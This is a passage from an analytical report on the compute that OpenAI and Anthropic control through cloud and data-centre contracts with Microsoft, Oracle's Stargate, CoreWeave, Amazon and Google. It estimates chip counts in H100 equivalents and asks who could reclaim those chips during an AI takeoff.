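The 25% that Epoch AI gives for the size of this partner-hosted inference, relative to OpenAI's own fleet, is a high estimate. In May 2026 it had suggested around 25%, with 50% as an upper bound, judging from OpenAI's revenue and the part of its compute that went to inference. Adding this capacity changes the end-2025 totals as follows, assuming that 16 million H100e were running worldwide and that OpenAI used half of its own fleet for research:

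| Chips credited to OpenAI | H100e | Share of running chips worldwide | Part used for OpenAI's research |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fleet it rents | 1.74M | 10.9% | 50% |
| The same, plus hosted models at 25% of that size | 2.18M | 13.6% | 40% |
| The same, plus hosted models at 50% of that size | 2.61M | 16.3% | 33% |

Including the hosted chips makes OpenAI look larger without adding any research compute. It also raises OpenAI's apparent gain from reallocating chips. If OpenAI stopped serving customers and used its whole rented fleet for research, its research compute would double. If it could also take over hosted chips equal to 25% of its fleet, its research compute would be 2.5 times its current level.

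OpenAI probably couldn't take over the chips Microsoft uses to serve its own customers, since Epoch AI says OpenAI has no operational control over them. To use them for research, OpenAI would have to persuade Microsoft to stop serving those customers and rent the chips to OpenAI instead.

The hardware could be a further obstacle. Microsoft told investors in 2026 that Maia 200, a chip it designed, was running both OpenAI's models and its own. If much of the hosted service moves to Maia chips, OpenAI might have to adapt research software that it wrote mainly for Nvidia chips.

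One argument for counting the hosted chips as OpenAI's has been much weaker since April 2026, when OpenAI stopped receiving a share of the revenue from them. Until then, Microsoft passed on 20% of that revenue, so the hosted chips earned money for OpenAI, as part of its own fleet does. Epoch AI notes that this share was probably well below the profit OpenAI made on serving customers itself.

The hosted service may also help OpenAI indirectly by taking on customers that OpenAI would otherwise serve. If OpenAI moved its own inference chips to research during a takeoff, some of its customers could switch to Azure and keep using its models. But OpenAI would lose their payments, and Microsoft would need enough spare chips to serve them. For a takeoff model, it seems better to count the hosted chips as Microsoft's.

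Microsoft's sales to ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, are a recent example of who controls this capacity. OpenAI blocks most Chinese companies from using its models directly. But in June, Constantin's *ByteDance is Microsoft's biggest AI customer* (2026) reported that ByteDance was on track to spend $1 billion a year with Microsoft, mostly on OpenAI's models. In November, The Information's *Microsoft Nears $500 Million Deal to Sell AI to ByteDance, Irking OpenAI* described advanced talks over roughly $500 million more.

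OpenAI had objected to Microsoft's reported talks with ByteDance. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *字节跳动被曝与微软洽谈 5 亿美元 Azure 合同，惹 OpenAI 强烈不满*, it told Microsoft that Chinese companies might use their access for distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a stronger model's outputs. Microsoft's executives replied that they had found no evidence of ByteDance doing this. CNA's *US lawmakers seek Microsoft briefing on reported AI deal talks with ByteDance* reports that a committee of the US House of Representatives has since asked Microsoft to brief it on the talks. Microsoft decides who can use the hosted chips, though OpenAI can object and the US government can apply pressure.

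Microsoft could also use OpenAI's models for its own AI research. Since October 2025 it has been free to pursue AGI independently. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone declared AGI, the October terms limited the computing power behind the resulting models. Microsoft described the limits as much larger than the systems that trained the leading models of the time. Its rights to OpenAI's research methods also covered models that OpenAI meant only for internal use. That could matter a great deal in a takeoff, when a lab might keep its best models to itself. The April 2026 announcement mentions only a license to "models and products", so it is unclear whether the license still covers internal models.

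### The five questions

The answers differ for the chips that OpenAI rents and those that host its models:

| | Chips OpenAI rents on Azure | Chips that host OpenAI's models for Microsoft's customers |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns them? | Microsoft, or a company that Microsoft rents from | Microsoft, or a company that Microsoft rents from |
| Who decides what runs on them? | OpenAI | Microsoft |
| Who may end the arrangement? | Not public | Microsoft; OpenAI has licensed its models through 2032 |
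| How soon could it end? | Not public, but probably years without a breach | As soon as Microsoft's contracts with its customers allow |
| Where would the capacity go? | Other Azure customers or Microsoft's own AI work | Other Azure customers or Microsoft's own AI work |

The gaps in the table are all in the contract for rented chips. OpenAI has made no public filing, and AIStockWire found no disclosed cancellation terms for most of the value of OpenAI's contracts. The best evidence on how long those contracts last comes from Microsoft's results call in January 2026. According to *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a summary of the call on the stock-research site StatementDog, Microsoft's managers told investors that most of its contracts for AI chips cover the chips' entire useful life. If OpenAI's do too, Microsoft would get the chips back only once they were nearly worn out or obsolete.

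Microsoft would also lose a lot by cutting OpenAI off. In the quarter that ended in September 2026, OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion, or about 11% of its revenue. That was more than Microsoft made from Xbox (Bishop 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*). OpenAI accounted for 45% of the future revenue that Microsoft had under contract at the time of the January call. Microsoft still owned about 24% of OpenAI in September, so cutting it off would damage Microsoft's own investment.

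OpenAI depends on Microsoft at least as heavily. Microsoft hasn't disclosed how the $10 billion was split between Azure and OpenAI's revenue share. If the share is 20%, OpenAI would have needed $25 billion of revenue that quarter for its payments under that share to make up half of the total. That is close to the $30.7 billion that Google Cloud took in, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). So at least $5 billion was probably for Azure. If OpenAI spends $50 billion on compute in 2026, or $12.5 billion in an average quarter, Microsoft supplied at least 40% of its compute by cost. This is a rough figure, because spending was probably rising through the year.

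OpenAI may be more likely to lose the chips over money than over strategy. At the end of September it owed Microsoft $7.2 billion for earlier business, up from $6 billion in June. There is no sign that any of this was overdue, but if a cash shortage made OpenAI miss a payment, Microsoft could gain a way out of the contract.

Microsoft could easily find other uses for the chips. It rents capacity to Anthropic and many others, and it develops its own MAI models. It could also use the withdrawn chips to run OpenAI's models in competition with OpenAI, since its license doesn't depend on OpenAI remaining a customer, as far as the published terms show.

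## Stargate, Oracle and CoreWeave

Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave supply most of the compute that OpenAI uses, according to Epoch AI. Much of Oracle's part is called Stargate, a name OpenAI and its partners have used for a company, a building program and individual data centers. Oracle has not published its contract with OpenAI. CoreWeave has filed a redacted copy of its own with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, so outsiders can check some of what OpenAI may do with CoreWeave's chips and when CoreWeave could take them back.

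### From a joint company to separate contracts

President Trump presented Stargate on 21 January 2025 with Altman, Oracle's founder Larry Ellison and Masayoshi Son, who runs the Japanese investment group SoftBank. SoftBank's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), a joint statement with OpenAI, describes a new company that would invest $500 billion over four years in AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States, starting with $100 billion immediately. SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment firm from Abu Dhabi, would be the first shareholders. According to Fortune (2025), SoftBank took financial responsibility and OpenAI operational responsibility, with Son as chairman. Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and the chip designer Arm joined as technology partners.

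If a company of this kind had bought the chips, OpenAI would have part-owned some of its compute, and an analyst would have had to decide whether to credit OpenAI with all, some or none of those chips. The supply contracts that have become public don't raise this problem, because each is between two companies. At Abilene, Texas, the first Stargate site, a developer called Crusoe leases buildings to Oracle, and Oracle sells computing capacity to OpenAI.

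Abilene was also under construction before Stargate was announced. Nine days after the announcement, S&P Global (2025) noted that the first $100 billion reportedly included projects already under way, such as Abilene.

Most of Oracle's commitment came later. In July 2025, Oracle and OpenAI agreed to develop 4.5 gigawatts beyond Abilene. Press reports that September put the price at about $300 billion over roughly five years. The two figures are roughly consistent. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $1.34 per H100e-hour, $60 billion a year would rent about 5.1 million H100e, and 4.5 gigawatts of IT power could run Nvidia GB200 chips totaling about 5.4 million H100e. Either number is about three times all the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The new capacity is planned for later years, though, and depends on Oracle finding the sites, power and money.

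### Abilene, layer by layer

At Abilene, several companies each control something that OpenAI needs:

| Layer | Company | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Land and buildings | Crusoe, on land from the energy company Lancium | Who leases buildings that have no tenant yet |
| Power | The Texas grid's operators, with a gas plant on the site | How much electricity the campus gets in a shortage |
| Chips | Nvidia as seller, Oracle as buyer | Nvidia: which buyers it supplies first. Oracle: who rents the chips after OpenAI |
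| Operation | Oracle | Maintenance, staff and physical access |
| Use | OpenAI | What the chips run |

Crusoe shares ownership of the buildings with outside investors, including the investment firm Blue Owl. Crusoe has little leverage over OpenAI once a building is leased, because the tenant is Oracle. Oracle takes risk from both Crusoe and OpenAI. If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would still owe Crusoe rent, but it would have the chips and could rent them to someone else.

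Oracle's operating role doesn't quite match the 2025 announcement, which gave OpenAI "operational responsibility" for Stargate. OpenAI may strongly influence what Oracle builds, but Oracle runs the machines, so Oracle's staff, not OpenAI's, could physically disconnect them.

The campus draws mainly on the regional grid, which includes nearby wind farms. O'Brien (2026), in *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want*, reports that Oracle has described the site's 350-megawatt gas plant as backup. The plant could supply less than a third of the 1.2 gigawatts planned for OpenAI, so the full campus would depend on the grid.

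### Planned gigawatts and working chips

By late March 2026, Crusoe had completed two buildings at Abilene for Oracle and OpenAI, with six more due by the end of the year. TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center* puts the total for all eight at an estimated 1.2 gigawatts.

If the buildings are of equal size, the two finished ones account for about 0.3 gigawatts. If that figure means IT power, it is enough for 360,000 H100e of GB200 chips. If it means gross power, it is enough for 210,000 to 330,000 H100e, using Epoch AI's range for overheads. Across both cases, the two buildings would hold 12 to 21% as much compute as OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and all eight would hold about 0.9 to 1.5 million H100e.

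Stargate's total planned capacity is 10 gigawatts, according to w.media's *Did Oracle and OpenAI scrap Texas data center expansion plans?* (2026). About 3% of that was running at Abilene in March. Ten gigawatts of IT power would run about 12 million H100e of GB200 chips, or 60% of all the AI compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Newer chips would provide more compute for the same power. OpenAI could not use the unbuilt capacity in a takeoff that started before it was running.

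CoreWeave (2026) reports the same kind of gap for its whole business. At the end of September 2026, it had over 1.7 gigawatts of active power and over 4.6 gigawatts under contract, so about 37% of its contracted power was active. Its active power had doubled since January. The contracted figure counts the power that CoreWeave has secured for its data centers, and it still has to equip much of that space with chips.

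### The expansion that went to Microsoft

Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI had discussed expanding the Abilene campus since mid-2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's massive Stargate data center canceled*. The expansion would have raised the campus's power from 1.2 gigawatts to around 2. On 7 March 2026, Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* reported that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped the expansion after long talks over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. The decision did not affect the eight original buildings, despite some headlines about a canceled data center.

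OpenAI confirmed the decision that month. Sachin Katti, its head of compute infrastructure, wrote that the company had considered expanding further but "ultimately chose to put that additional capacity in other locations". He said OpenAI had more than half a dozen US sites under development, including one with Oracle in Wisconsin. His account and Bloomberg's are compatible, since a company that cannot agree on financing at one site may well prefer another. TechRadar suggests that OpenAI wanted sites that could take newer chips, and Tom's Hardware cites reliability problems at the operator.

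Meta soon considered leasing the space, and Nvidia helped bring Meta and Crusoe together. The news site Catenaa, citing Bloomberg, reports that Nvidia paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit so that the expansion would use its chips rather than AMD's. On 24 March, Shih (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, Oracle Cloud stop expanding further on Stargate data centre in Abilene* that Microsoft would reportedly lease 700 megawatts from Crusoe. Crusoe announced the deal on 27 March. Microsoft would get two new buildings and a 900-megawatt power plant beside OpenAI's part of the campus, which would bring the site to 2.1 gigawatts.

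The increase from 1.2 to 2.1 gigawatts is 900 megawatts, but Shih's report gives 700. The smaller figure may be IT power and the larger one gross power, since their ratio of about 1.3 is within Epoch AI's usual range.

Crusoe had a new tenant three weeks after Bloomberg's report. This is good evidence that a data-center developer with power and land can replace a tenant fast, at least in a market as short of capacity as 2026's. It is much weaker evidence about chips already in use. Catenaa describes the plans to lease the expansion as tentative, so Crusoe didn't have to take anything away from OpenAI, and the buildings did not yet exist. During a takeoff lasting a few months, such a swap would change neither OpenAI's compute nor the new tenant's.

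The swap also didn't necessarily widen the gap between OpenAI and Microsoft by 700 megawatts. OpenAI may have replaced the capacity elsewhere, as Katti said. Microsoft could use the new buildings for its own models, for other Azure customers, or for OpenAI. In that last case, OpenAI would rent through Microsoft the capacity it had declined to rent through Oracle, but Microsoft would have decided how to use it.

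### OpenAI's orders from CoreWeave

In March 2025, CoreWeave (2025) announced a deal worth up to $11.9 billion to supply OpenAI with dedicated capacity for training and running its models. CoreWeave also issued OpenAI $350 million in stock. The financial site TipRanks, citing CoreWeave's quarterly filing that spring, reported that OpenAI had committed to pay up to $11.9 billion through October 2030 and up to another $4 billion through April 2029. A third deal for up to $6.5 billion followed, and by November CoreWeave (2025) gave the total as about $22.4 billion.

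If the three orders run for five, four and five years respectively, with even payments, OpenAI would pay CoreWeave about $4.7 billion a year. At $1.34 per H100e-hour, that would rent about 400,000 H100e. This is a little under a quarter of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025, though CoreWeave had probably not delivered all the rented capacity by then.

The words "up to" matter because CoreWeave's filings make the payments subject to its delivering the capacity and keeping it available. OpenAI is therefore firmly committed to paying for working machines, but it will get the promised machines only if CoreWeave can install them. According to CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*, committed contracts generally start either on a fixed date or when CoreWeave delivers the capacity. Their average length, weighted by value, rose from four years to five during 2025.

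CoreWeave depends on its landlords and suppliers to deliver on time. It leases most of its data-center space and does not control how the landlords operate it. It buys from Nvidia and other suppliers through individual purchase orders, without a long-term guarantee of supply. CoreWeave can't easily switch to another chip maker, because its customers' contracts specify Nvidia chips.

In November 2025 CoreWeave disclosed that an outside developer was late with some data centers. Fortune (2025) reported that the affected customer accepted a new schedule and a later end date, which kept the full value of the contract. The customer still had fewer chips than planned in the meantime. If such a delay meant the chips arrived after a takeoff had ended, the extra months at the end of the contract would not help the customer.

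### The terms, and the gaps in them

CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, which Altman and CoreWeave's chief executive Michael Intrator signed in May 2025, sets the general rules for all these orders. CoreWeave left out many of the numbers before filing it:

| Subject | Public | Redacted or in unpublished order forms |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved capacity | OpenAI has exclusive use of a set amount and type of hardware | How much hardware, and when it arrives |
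| Length | The agreement lasts until every order has ended | The orders' own terms |
| Payment | OpenAI may not withhold undisputed fees | Prices and payment deadlines |
| Termination for cause | Either side may end the deal after an unfixed material breach, or if the other becomes insolvent | How many days the other side has to fix a breach |
| After termination | CoreWeave keeps serving OpenAI for a transition period and gives two weeks' notice before it stops | The period's minimum and maximum length |
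| Damages | Each side's liability has a cap, with exceptions | The cap |

OpenAI gets bare-metal access, meaning it uses the machines directly, with little of CoreWeave's software in between. CoreWeave may not look at OpenAI's data unless the law requires it, and it may not change the agreed technical specifications without OpenAI's written consent. CoreWeave's agreements with both OpenAI and Meta define reserved capacity as exclusive use.

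OpenAI may use CoreWeave's machines for its own business and that of companies it controls, including to serve customers, but it may not rent out or resell the capacity to anyone else without CoreWeave's agreement. In a takeoff, it could move a CoreWeave cluster from ChatGPT to research, but it would need permission to lend the cluster to another AI lab. Under the published text, a company that bought OpenAI outright could take over the contract without CoreWeave's consent, but CoreWeave redacted a passage after this rule that might qualify it.

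Neither OpenAI nor CoreWeave has a general right to end the contract at will. If OpenAI uses the machines unlawfully or breaks the acceptable-use policy, CoreWeave cannot end the contract on those grounds, and its only remedy is to make OpenAI cover the costs of third-party claims. OpenAI may end an order if an event outside either side's control, such as a war or a power outage, interrupts service for 30 days in a row.

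CoreWeave can suspend service for a few reasons, including a law-enforcement order or a binding demand from a regulator with authority over CoreWeave. Such an order or demand allows suspension only for as long as it requires. So a government that wanted to stop OpenAI from using these chips might not need to break the contract, but the agreement would not by itself give the chips to another developer.

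Missing a payment is probably the quickest commercial way for OpenAI to lose the chips. CoreWeave may suspend service if OpenAI leaves undisputed fees unpaid past a deadline, which CoreWeave redacted. A party can get more time to fix another kind of breach if it is working on it, but not to make a missed payment. OpenAI must also warn CoreWeave if it expects to be unable to pay within the next four months. The text after that requirement is also redacted, so it is unclear what CoreWeave could do once warned.

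If CoreWeave ends the deal for nonpayment, it may reassign or sell the servers after the transition period. OpenAI would still owe an amount that CoreWeave has not disclosed, less whatever CoreWeave earned from the servers. CoreWeave must make its best efforts to find a new user, which would reduce OpenAI's debt but also move the chips to someone else sooner.

CoreWeave could break the contract and take the chips back if another customer offered enough, and the cap on damages might still protect it. The cap doesn't apply to "willful misconduct", but New York law governs the agreement, and the state's highest court ruled on a similar exception in 1994, in a dispute between the insurer Metropolitan Life and its software supplier Noble Lowndes. It held that the exception did not cover a company that broke a contract for its own economic gain. Nobody outside the two companies knows how high the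 cap is.

The published terms may not be the ones that apply, because an order form overrides the main agreement where the two conflict. An order form that CoreWeave has not filed could contain a special right to cancel one cluster.

### Who could take the chips, and who would get them

Oracle owns the chips at Abilene and CoreWeave owns those in its service, though CoreWeave's lenders have claims on many of them. OpenAI decides what runs on the CoreWeave machines. It very likely does at Abilene too, since Oracle developed the site for OpenAI's use, but the contract that would confirm this is private.

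Because of the same gap, two of the five questions remain open for Oracle, namely who may end the arrangement and how soon. The answers for CoreWeave are partly known. If both sides keep to the contract, OpenAI has the chips until at least 2029 or 2030 under the two orders with known dates. If OpenAI stopped paying, it could lose access within the undisclosed deadlines, which may be weeks or months. Counting these chips as OpenAI's seems right for a takeoff of a year or less, as long as OpenAI can pay its bills.

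CoreWeave could easily find another user for its chips. Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026) reports that Intrator told analysts in November that CoreWeave could sell all its capacity at once but was choosing to hold some back. Rental prices for its older chips had risen 30 to 50% in a quarter. Rising prices give a supplier more reason to take back chips it had rented out cheaply, and they make a contract that forbids this more valuable to the customer. If demand collapsed, a deal described in Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025) would require Nvidia to buy capacity that CoreWeave's customers left unused, up to 2032.

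Oracle has no leading AI lab, so it would most likely rent reclaimed chips to other cloud customers. CoreWeave already supplies OpenAI's closest competitors. Besides its contract with Meta, it signed a multiyear deal in April 2026 to supply Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave’s AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026). If OpenAI's full 400,000 H100e had been running at the end of 2025, and OpenAI had defaulted and Anthropic had taken them all, Anthropic would have overtaken OpenAI. On Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI would have fallen from 1.74 million to 1.34 million H100e, and Anthropic would have risen from 1.19 million to 1.59 million.

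## Anthropic's cloud contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Anthropic's main cloud suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All three also own shares in Anthropic, sell Claude to their customers and build competing models. Outsiders know more about these contracts than about OpenAI's with Microsoft or Oracle, because Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026 and had to describe its largest commitments in a prospectus. Anthropic says it must pay the three companies at least $276 billion over the next seven to ten years, even if it doesn't use the capacity.

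### Suppliers with a stake in Anthropic

Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic since 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. In early December, Protos' *Amazon cash burn accelerates as it waits to sell Anthropic shares* valued the holding at $386 billion, about 14% of Amazon's own market value, assuming Amazon converts all its loan notes into shares. Sostav's *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO* puts Amazon's share of Anthropic after the listing at 14.7%, or 23.8% if it converts every note, and Google's at 13.7%. Microsoft, whose stake is much smaller, agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion.

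The suppliers have little say in how Anthropic is run. Their shares are mostly non-voting. Under the structure in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' company has 50.1% of the general vote, and a separate trust elects most of the directors. Amazon has neither a board seat nor an observer, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. The suppliers' power over Anthropic's compute therefore comes from the contracts and from owning the machines.

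The shares give Amazon and Google a reason not to harm Anthropic. If Amazon stopped supplying Anthropic with compute and Anthropic's share price halved, Amazon would lose about $193 billion on paper, more than Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon over ten years. Google's incentive is weaker because it owns all of DeepMind and only about a seventh of Anthropic. If a dollar of value moved from Anthropic to DeepMind, Google would gain 86 cents overall.

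Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that its suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs". Companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, so the warning is weak evidence that any supplier plans to do this. RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) relays reports that Anthropic was struggling to get enough capacity from the three clouds, which increasingly saw it as a competitor. Rivalry is one possible reason, but chips were scarce for everyone in 2026. Refusing to sell Anthropic more capacity is also a much milder step than taking back what it already rents.

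### The minimum payments

Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, gives these terms from the amended prospectus of 2 November:

| Supplier | Minimum | Period | Average per year | When Anthropic may cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion | Not reported |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion | If Amazon commits a material breach and does not fix it |
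| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion | If Microsoft commits such a breach, or for any batch of capacity it has not delivered |

Figures for these commitments go out of date within weeks. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*, reported the same Amazon and Microsoft amounts from the first public version of the prospectus, a week earlier, but a lower Google minimum of $114.5 billion. In the confidential draft that CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* described in late September, Google's minimum was $111.1 billion and Microsoft's was only $31.4 billion.

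Other figures for Google are larger because they cover more. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic expects to pay Google "and other providers" another $125 billion to $150 billion for TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031. In May, The Decoder reported that Anthropic had committed to spend $200 billion with Google over five years. Press totals like this may include spending that Anthropic expects but has not guaranteed.

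Outsiders can only partly check Anthropic's summary of the terms. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the 33 exhibits that Anthropic filed in October. They include redacted financing agreements with Amazon and Google, but no cloud service contract like the one CoreWeave published. The suppliers' own filings also help little. Of the three, only Amazon names its relationship with Anthropic in its 2026 filings, according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

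Google and Amazon each have what lawyers call a true-up. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum, it pays the difference. With a minimum $M$ and actual spending $S$, it pays

$$\max(S, M)$$

Until Anthropic's spending reaches $M$, using another chip-hour doesn't increase what it will eventually pay, so it has little reason to leave capacity idle or move work to another supplier.

The contracts set minimums in dollars, so the number of chips they cover depends on the price. The three minimums average about $34 billion a year, which would rent about 2.9 million H100e at $1.34 per H100e-hour, or 2.2 million if prices were 30% higher. Both figures are well above the 1.19 million H100e that Anthropic had at the end of 2025. But Anthropic's actual prices are private, and its payments may rise over time.

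Anthropic may well exceed the minimums. It spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or $39 billion a year at that pace, although part of this went to other suppliers.

### What the terms protect

A contract that neither side can cancel protects the customer from losing its chips to a higher bidder and the supplier from a customer that wants to leave early. Anthropic told investors that its Microsoft commitment "is non-cancelable except in the event of Microsoft's uncured material breach", according to CNA. This describes when Anthropic could cancel but not when Microsoft could, so Microsoft's protection is clear but Anthropic's is uncertain.

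Anthropic describes its equipment leases with Broadcom differently, as non-cancelable by either party except after a default. The difference may mean nothing, since a company listing its own debts has little reason to explain when its creditors could end the contracts. Still, "non-cancelable" does not prove that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have given up every right to end service early.

Anthropic has some indirect protection, because a supplier that took back contracted chips without cause would probably commit the kind of breach that frees Anthropic from its minimum spending commitment. Microsoft would then lose an average of $6.7 billion a year. If rental prices had risen 30% since it signed, it could rent the same chips to someone else for about $2 billion a year more than Anthropic pays, minus any damages it owed Anthropic. That is a small gain for a cloud company with $90 billion of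 revenue in a quarter. Microsoft might still take the chips back if it wanted them for its own AI lab during a takeoff. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the contracts cap damages, as CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI does.

As with CoreWeave and OpenAI, the most obvious ground on which a supplier could cut off service is non-payment, which looks unlikely for the next year. Anthropic has committed to pay all its suppliers a total of $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September 2026. Sean calculates that it had $146.7 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit before the stock sale. Selling the 801 million new shares listed in its final amendment at the $83 offer price would have added about $66 billion.

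Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many of Anthropic's customers can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026, customers had contractually committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases. If demand falls, Anthropic could therefore owe minimum payments that it had expected its customers to fund.

### Capacity that arrives late

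A minimum payment doesn't ensure that the chips arrive on time. According to Sean, Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the capacity it rents from other companies was running late. Anthropic can save money by canceling any batch that Microsoft hasn't delivered, but it would still have to find the compute elsewhere, and in a short takeoff it might not find any in time.

The reported terms for Google and Amazon don't cover whether a delay reduces the minimum Anthropic must spend. If Google delivered two years late, Anthropic might have too few chips to spend the promised amount on, and a true-up that ignored the delay would still require it to pay the difference. It seems unlikely that Anthropic agreed to this, but confirming it would require seeing the contracts.

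Late delivery by Amazon could also hold up Anthropic's funding. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in $5 billion installments, which depend on computing-capacity milestones, Mint reports. Anthropic redacted the capacity amounts in the published agreement. If a milestone requires Amazon's data centers to be running, a construction delay could delay both the chips and the money.

The capacity still to come is large compared with what Anthropic had at the end of 2025, which OpenAI's memo put at 1.4 gigawatts. In October 2025, Google agreed to supply up to a million TPUs and more than a gigawatt by the end of 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic announces massive AI chip deal with Google*. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced several more gigawatts of TPUs, starting in 2027. A funding statement published by GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, lists five gigawatts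 from Google and Broadcom and up to five from Amazon. As with Stargate, a takeoff model should leave out capacity that isn't running yet.

### Project Rainier

Project Rainier is Amazon's program to build data centers for Anthropic around its own AI chip, Trainium. Epoch AI estimates that the project's Indiana campus held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025. Each can do about two-thirds as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so the campus had about 470,000 H100e. Its IT power was more than 600 megawatts. The campus held about 40% of Anthropic's compute at the time and 3 to 4% of the compute running worldwide.

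Epoch AI presumes that Anthropic is the campus's only or main user, because many reports say Amazon built it for Anthropic. Mint also describes the campus as dedicated to training and running Anthropic's models. At least one industry analyst assigns Anthropic a second Amazon site, in Mississippi, with about 200,000 H100e, but the evidence for this is weaker. Taking both sites into account, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was getting 500,000 to 700,000 H100e of Trainium from Amazon.

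For the Indiana campus, the ways of counting give these results:

| Count | Who gets the 470,000 H100e? | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Owned | Amazon | Very little |
| Used | Anthropic | Whether Amazon runs anything else there |
| Controlled for the next month | Probably Anthropic | Amazon operates the site and could physically disconnect it |
| Controlled for the next year | Probably Anthropic | The terms on which Amazon could end the service |

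The $110 billion contract may not cover this campus. Amazon had the campus running in 2025, before the contract's term began in May 2026, so an earlier agreement presumably applied at first. The new contract may have absorbed that agreement, or the two may run side by side with different terms. Assuming that Anthropic has these particular chips until 2036 goes beyond what it has published.

Amazon would have trouble finding another tenant for the campus quickly. Anthropic is by far the largest outside customer for Trainium, and other developers have written most of their software for Nvidia chips. In UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, an analyst at the ratings agency KBRA says Google's TPUs are also harder to rent to someone new than Nvidia chips. Amazon is therefore less likely to take the campus back for the money. If it did, it would probably use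 many of the chips for its own models.

By median estimates for the end of 2025, losing the Indiana campus would have cut Anthropic's compute from 1.19 million H100e to about 720,000, below the 996,000 at Meta's lab. Amazon's own lab would have gained 470,000.

### Claude models sold through the clouds

Customers can buy Claude from Anthropic or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. In a cloud sale, the cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Hindustan Times reports that cloud sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023.

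When a customer pays Amazon $1.00 to use Claude, Anthropic records the whole dollar as revenue and Amazon's fee as an expense. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) estimates that the fee averaged about 16 cents in 2025. Anthropic also pays for the compute used. OpenAI, by contrast, used to record only its 20-cent share of a dollar spent on Microsoft's service, and it did not pay for the compute.

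Epoch AI follows this accounting when it includes the compute used for Claude sold through cloud providers in Anthropic's total. It also has a practical reason to do so, because reports of Anthropic's compute spending probably include spending on this compute and don't give enough detail to subtract it.

Epoch AI estimated in September that Claude sales through cloud providers used roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. It started from $360 million in fees and assumed that the clouds kept 20 to 40% of sales, which implied sales of about $1 billion. Later that month, Reuters obtained Anthropic's confidential prospectus, which listed almost the same fees but $2.16 billion in sales through Amazon and Google. Sales were therefore about twice Epoch AI's estimate, and the clouds kept a smaller share than it had assumed.

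The share of compute can be worked out again from the prospectus. If cloud sales make up a share $r$ of revenue and serving paying customers takes a share $s$ of compute, then cloud-sold Claude takes about

$$r \times s$$

of the total, assuming that a dollar of sales needs the same compute through either channel. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that serving customers took at most 44% of compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. With cloud sales at 47% and 48% of revenue, the result is up to 21% for 2025 and up to 13% for 2026. The true figures may be lower, because Anthropic may serve some customers from its own rented capacity even though a cloud company sends the bill.

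The choice matters for comparing Anthropic with OpenAI, whose total probably leaves out the models that Microsoft hosts. These are the totals for the end of 2025 under more even treatment:

| Treatment of cloud-sold models | OpenAI (H100e) | Anthropic (H100e) | OpenAI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's: left out for OpenAI, included for Anthropic | 1.74M | 1.19M | 46% |
| Left out for both, at 10% of Anthropic's compute | 1.74M | 1.07M | 63% |
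| Left out for both, at 20% of Anthropic's compute | 1.74M | 0.95M | 83% |
| Included for both, with OpenAI's at 25% of its fleet | 2.18M | 1.19M | 83% |

Accounting rules don't determine who can repurpose the chips. Anthropic has a stronger claim to the chips than OpenAI does because it pays for the capacity and, by its own account, contracts directly with the customers. But Amazon or Google would have their own reasons to object if Anthropic stopped serving businesses that buy Claude through their clouds. For a takeoff model, it seems reasonable to count this compute as used by Anthropic, but not as compute it could quickly move to research.

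### One pool of chips

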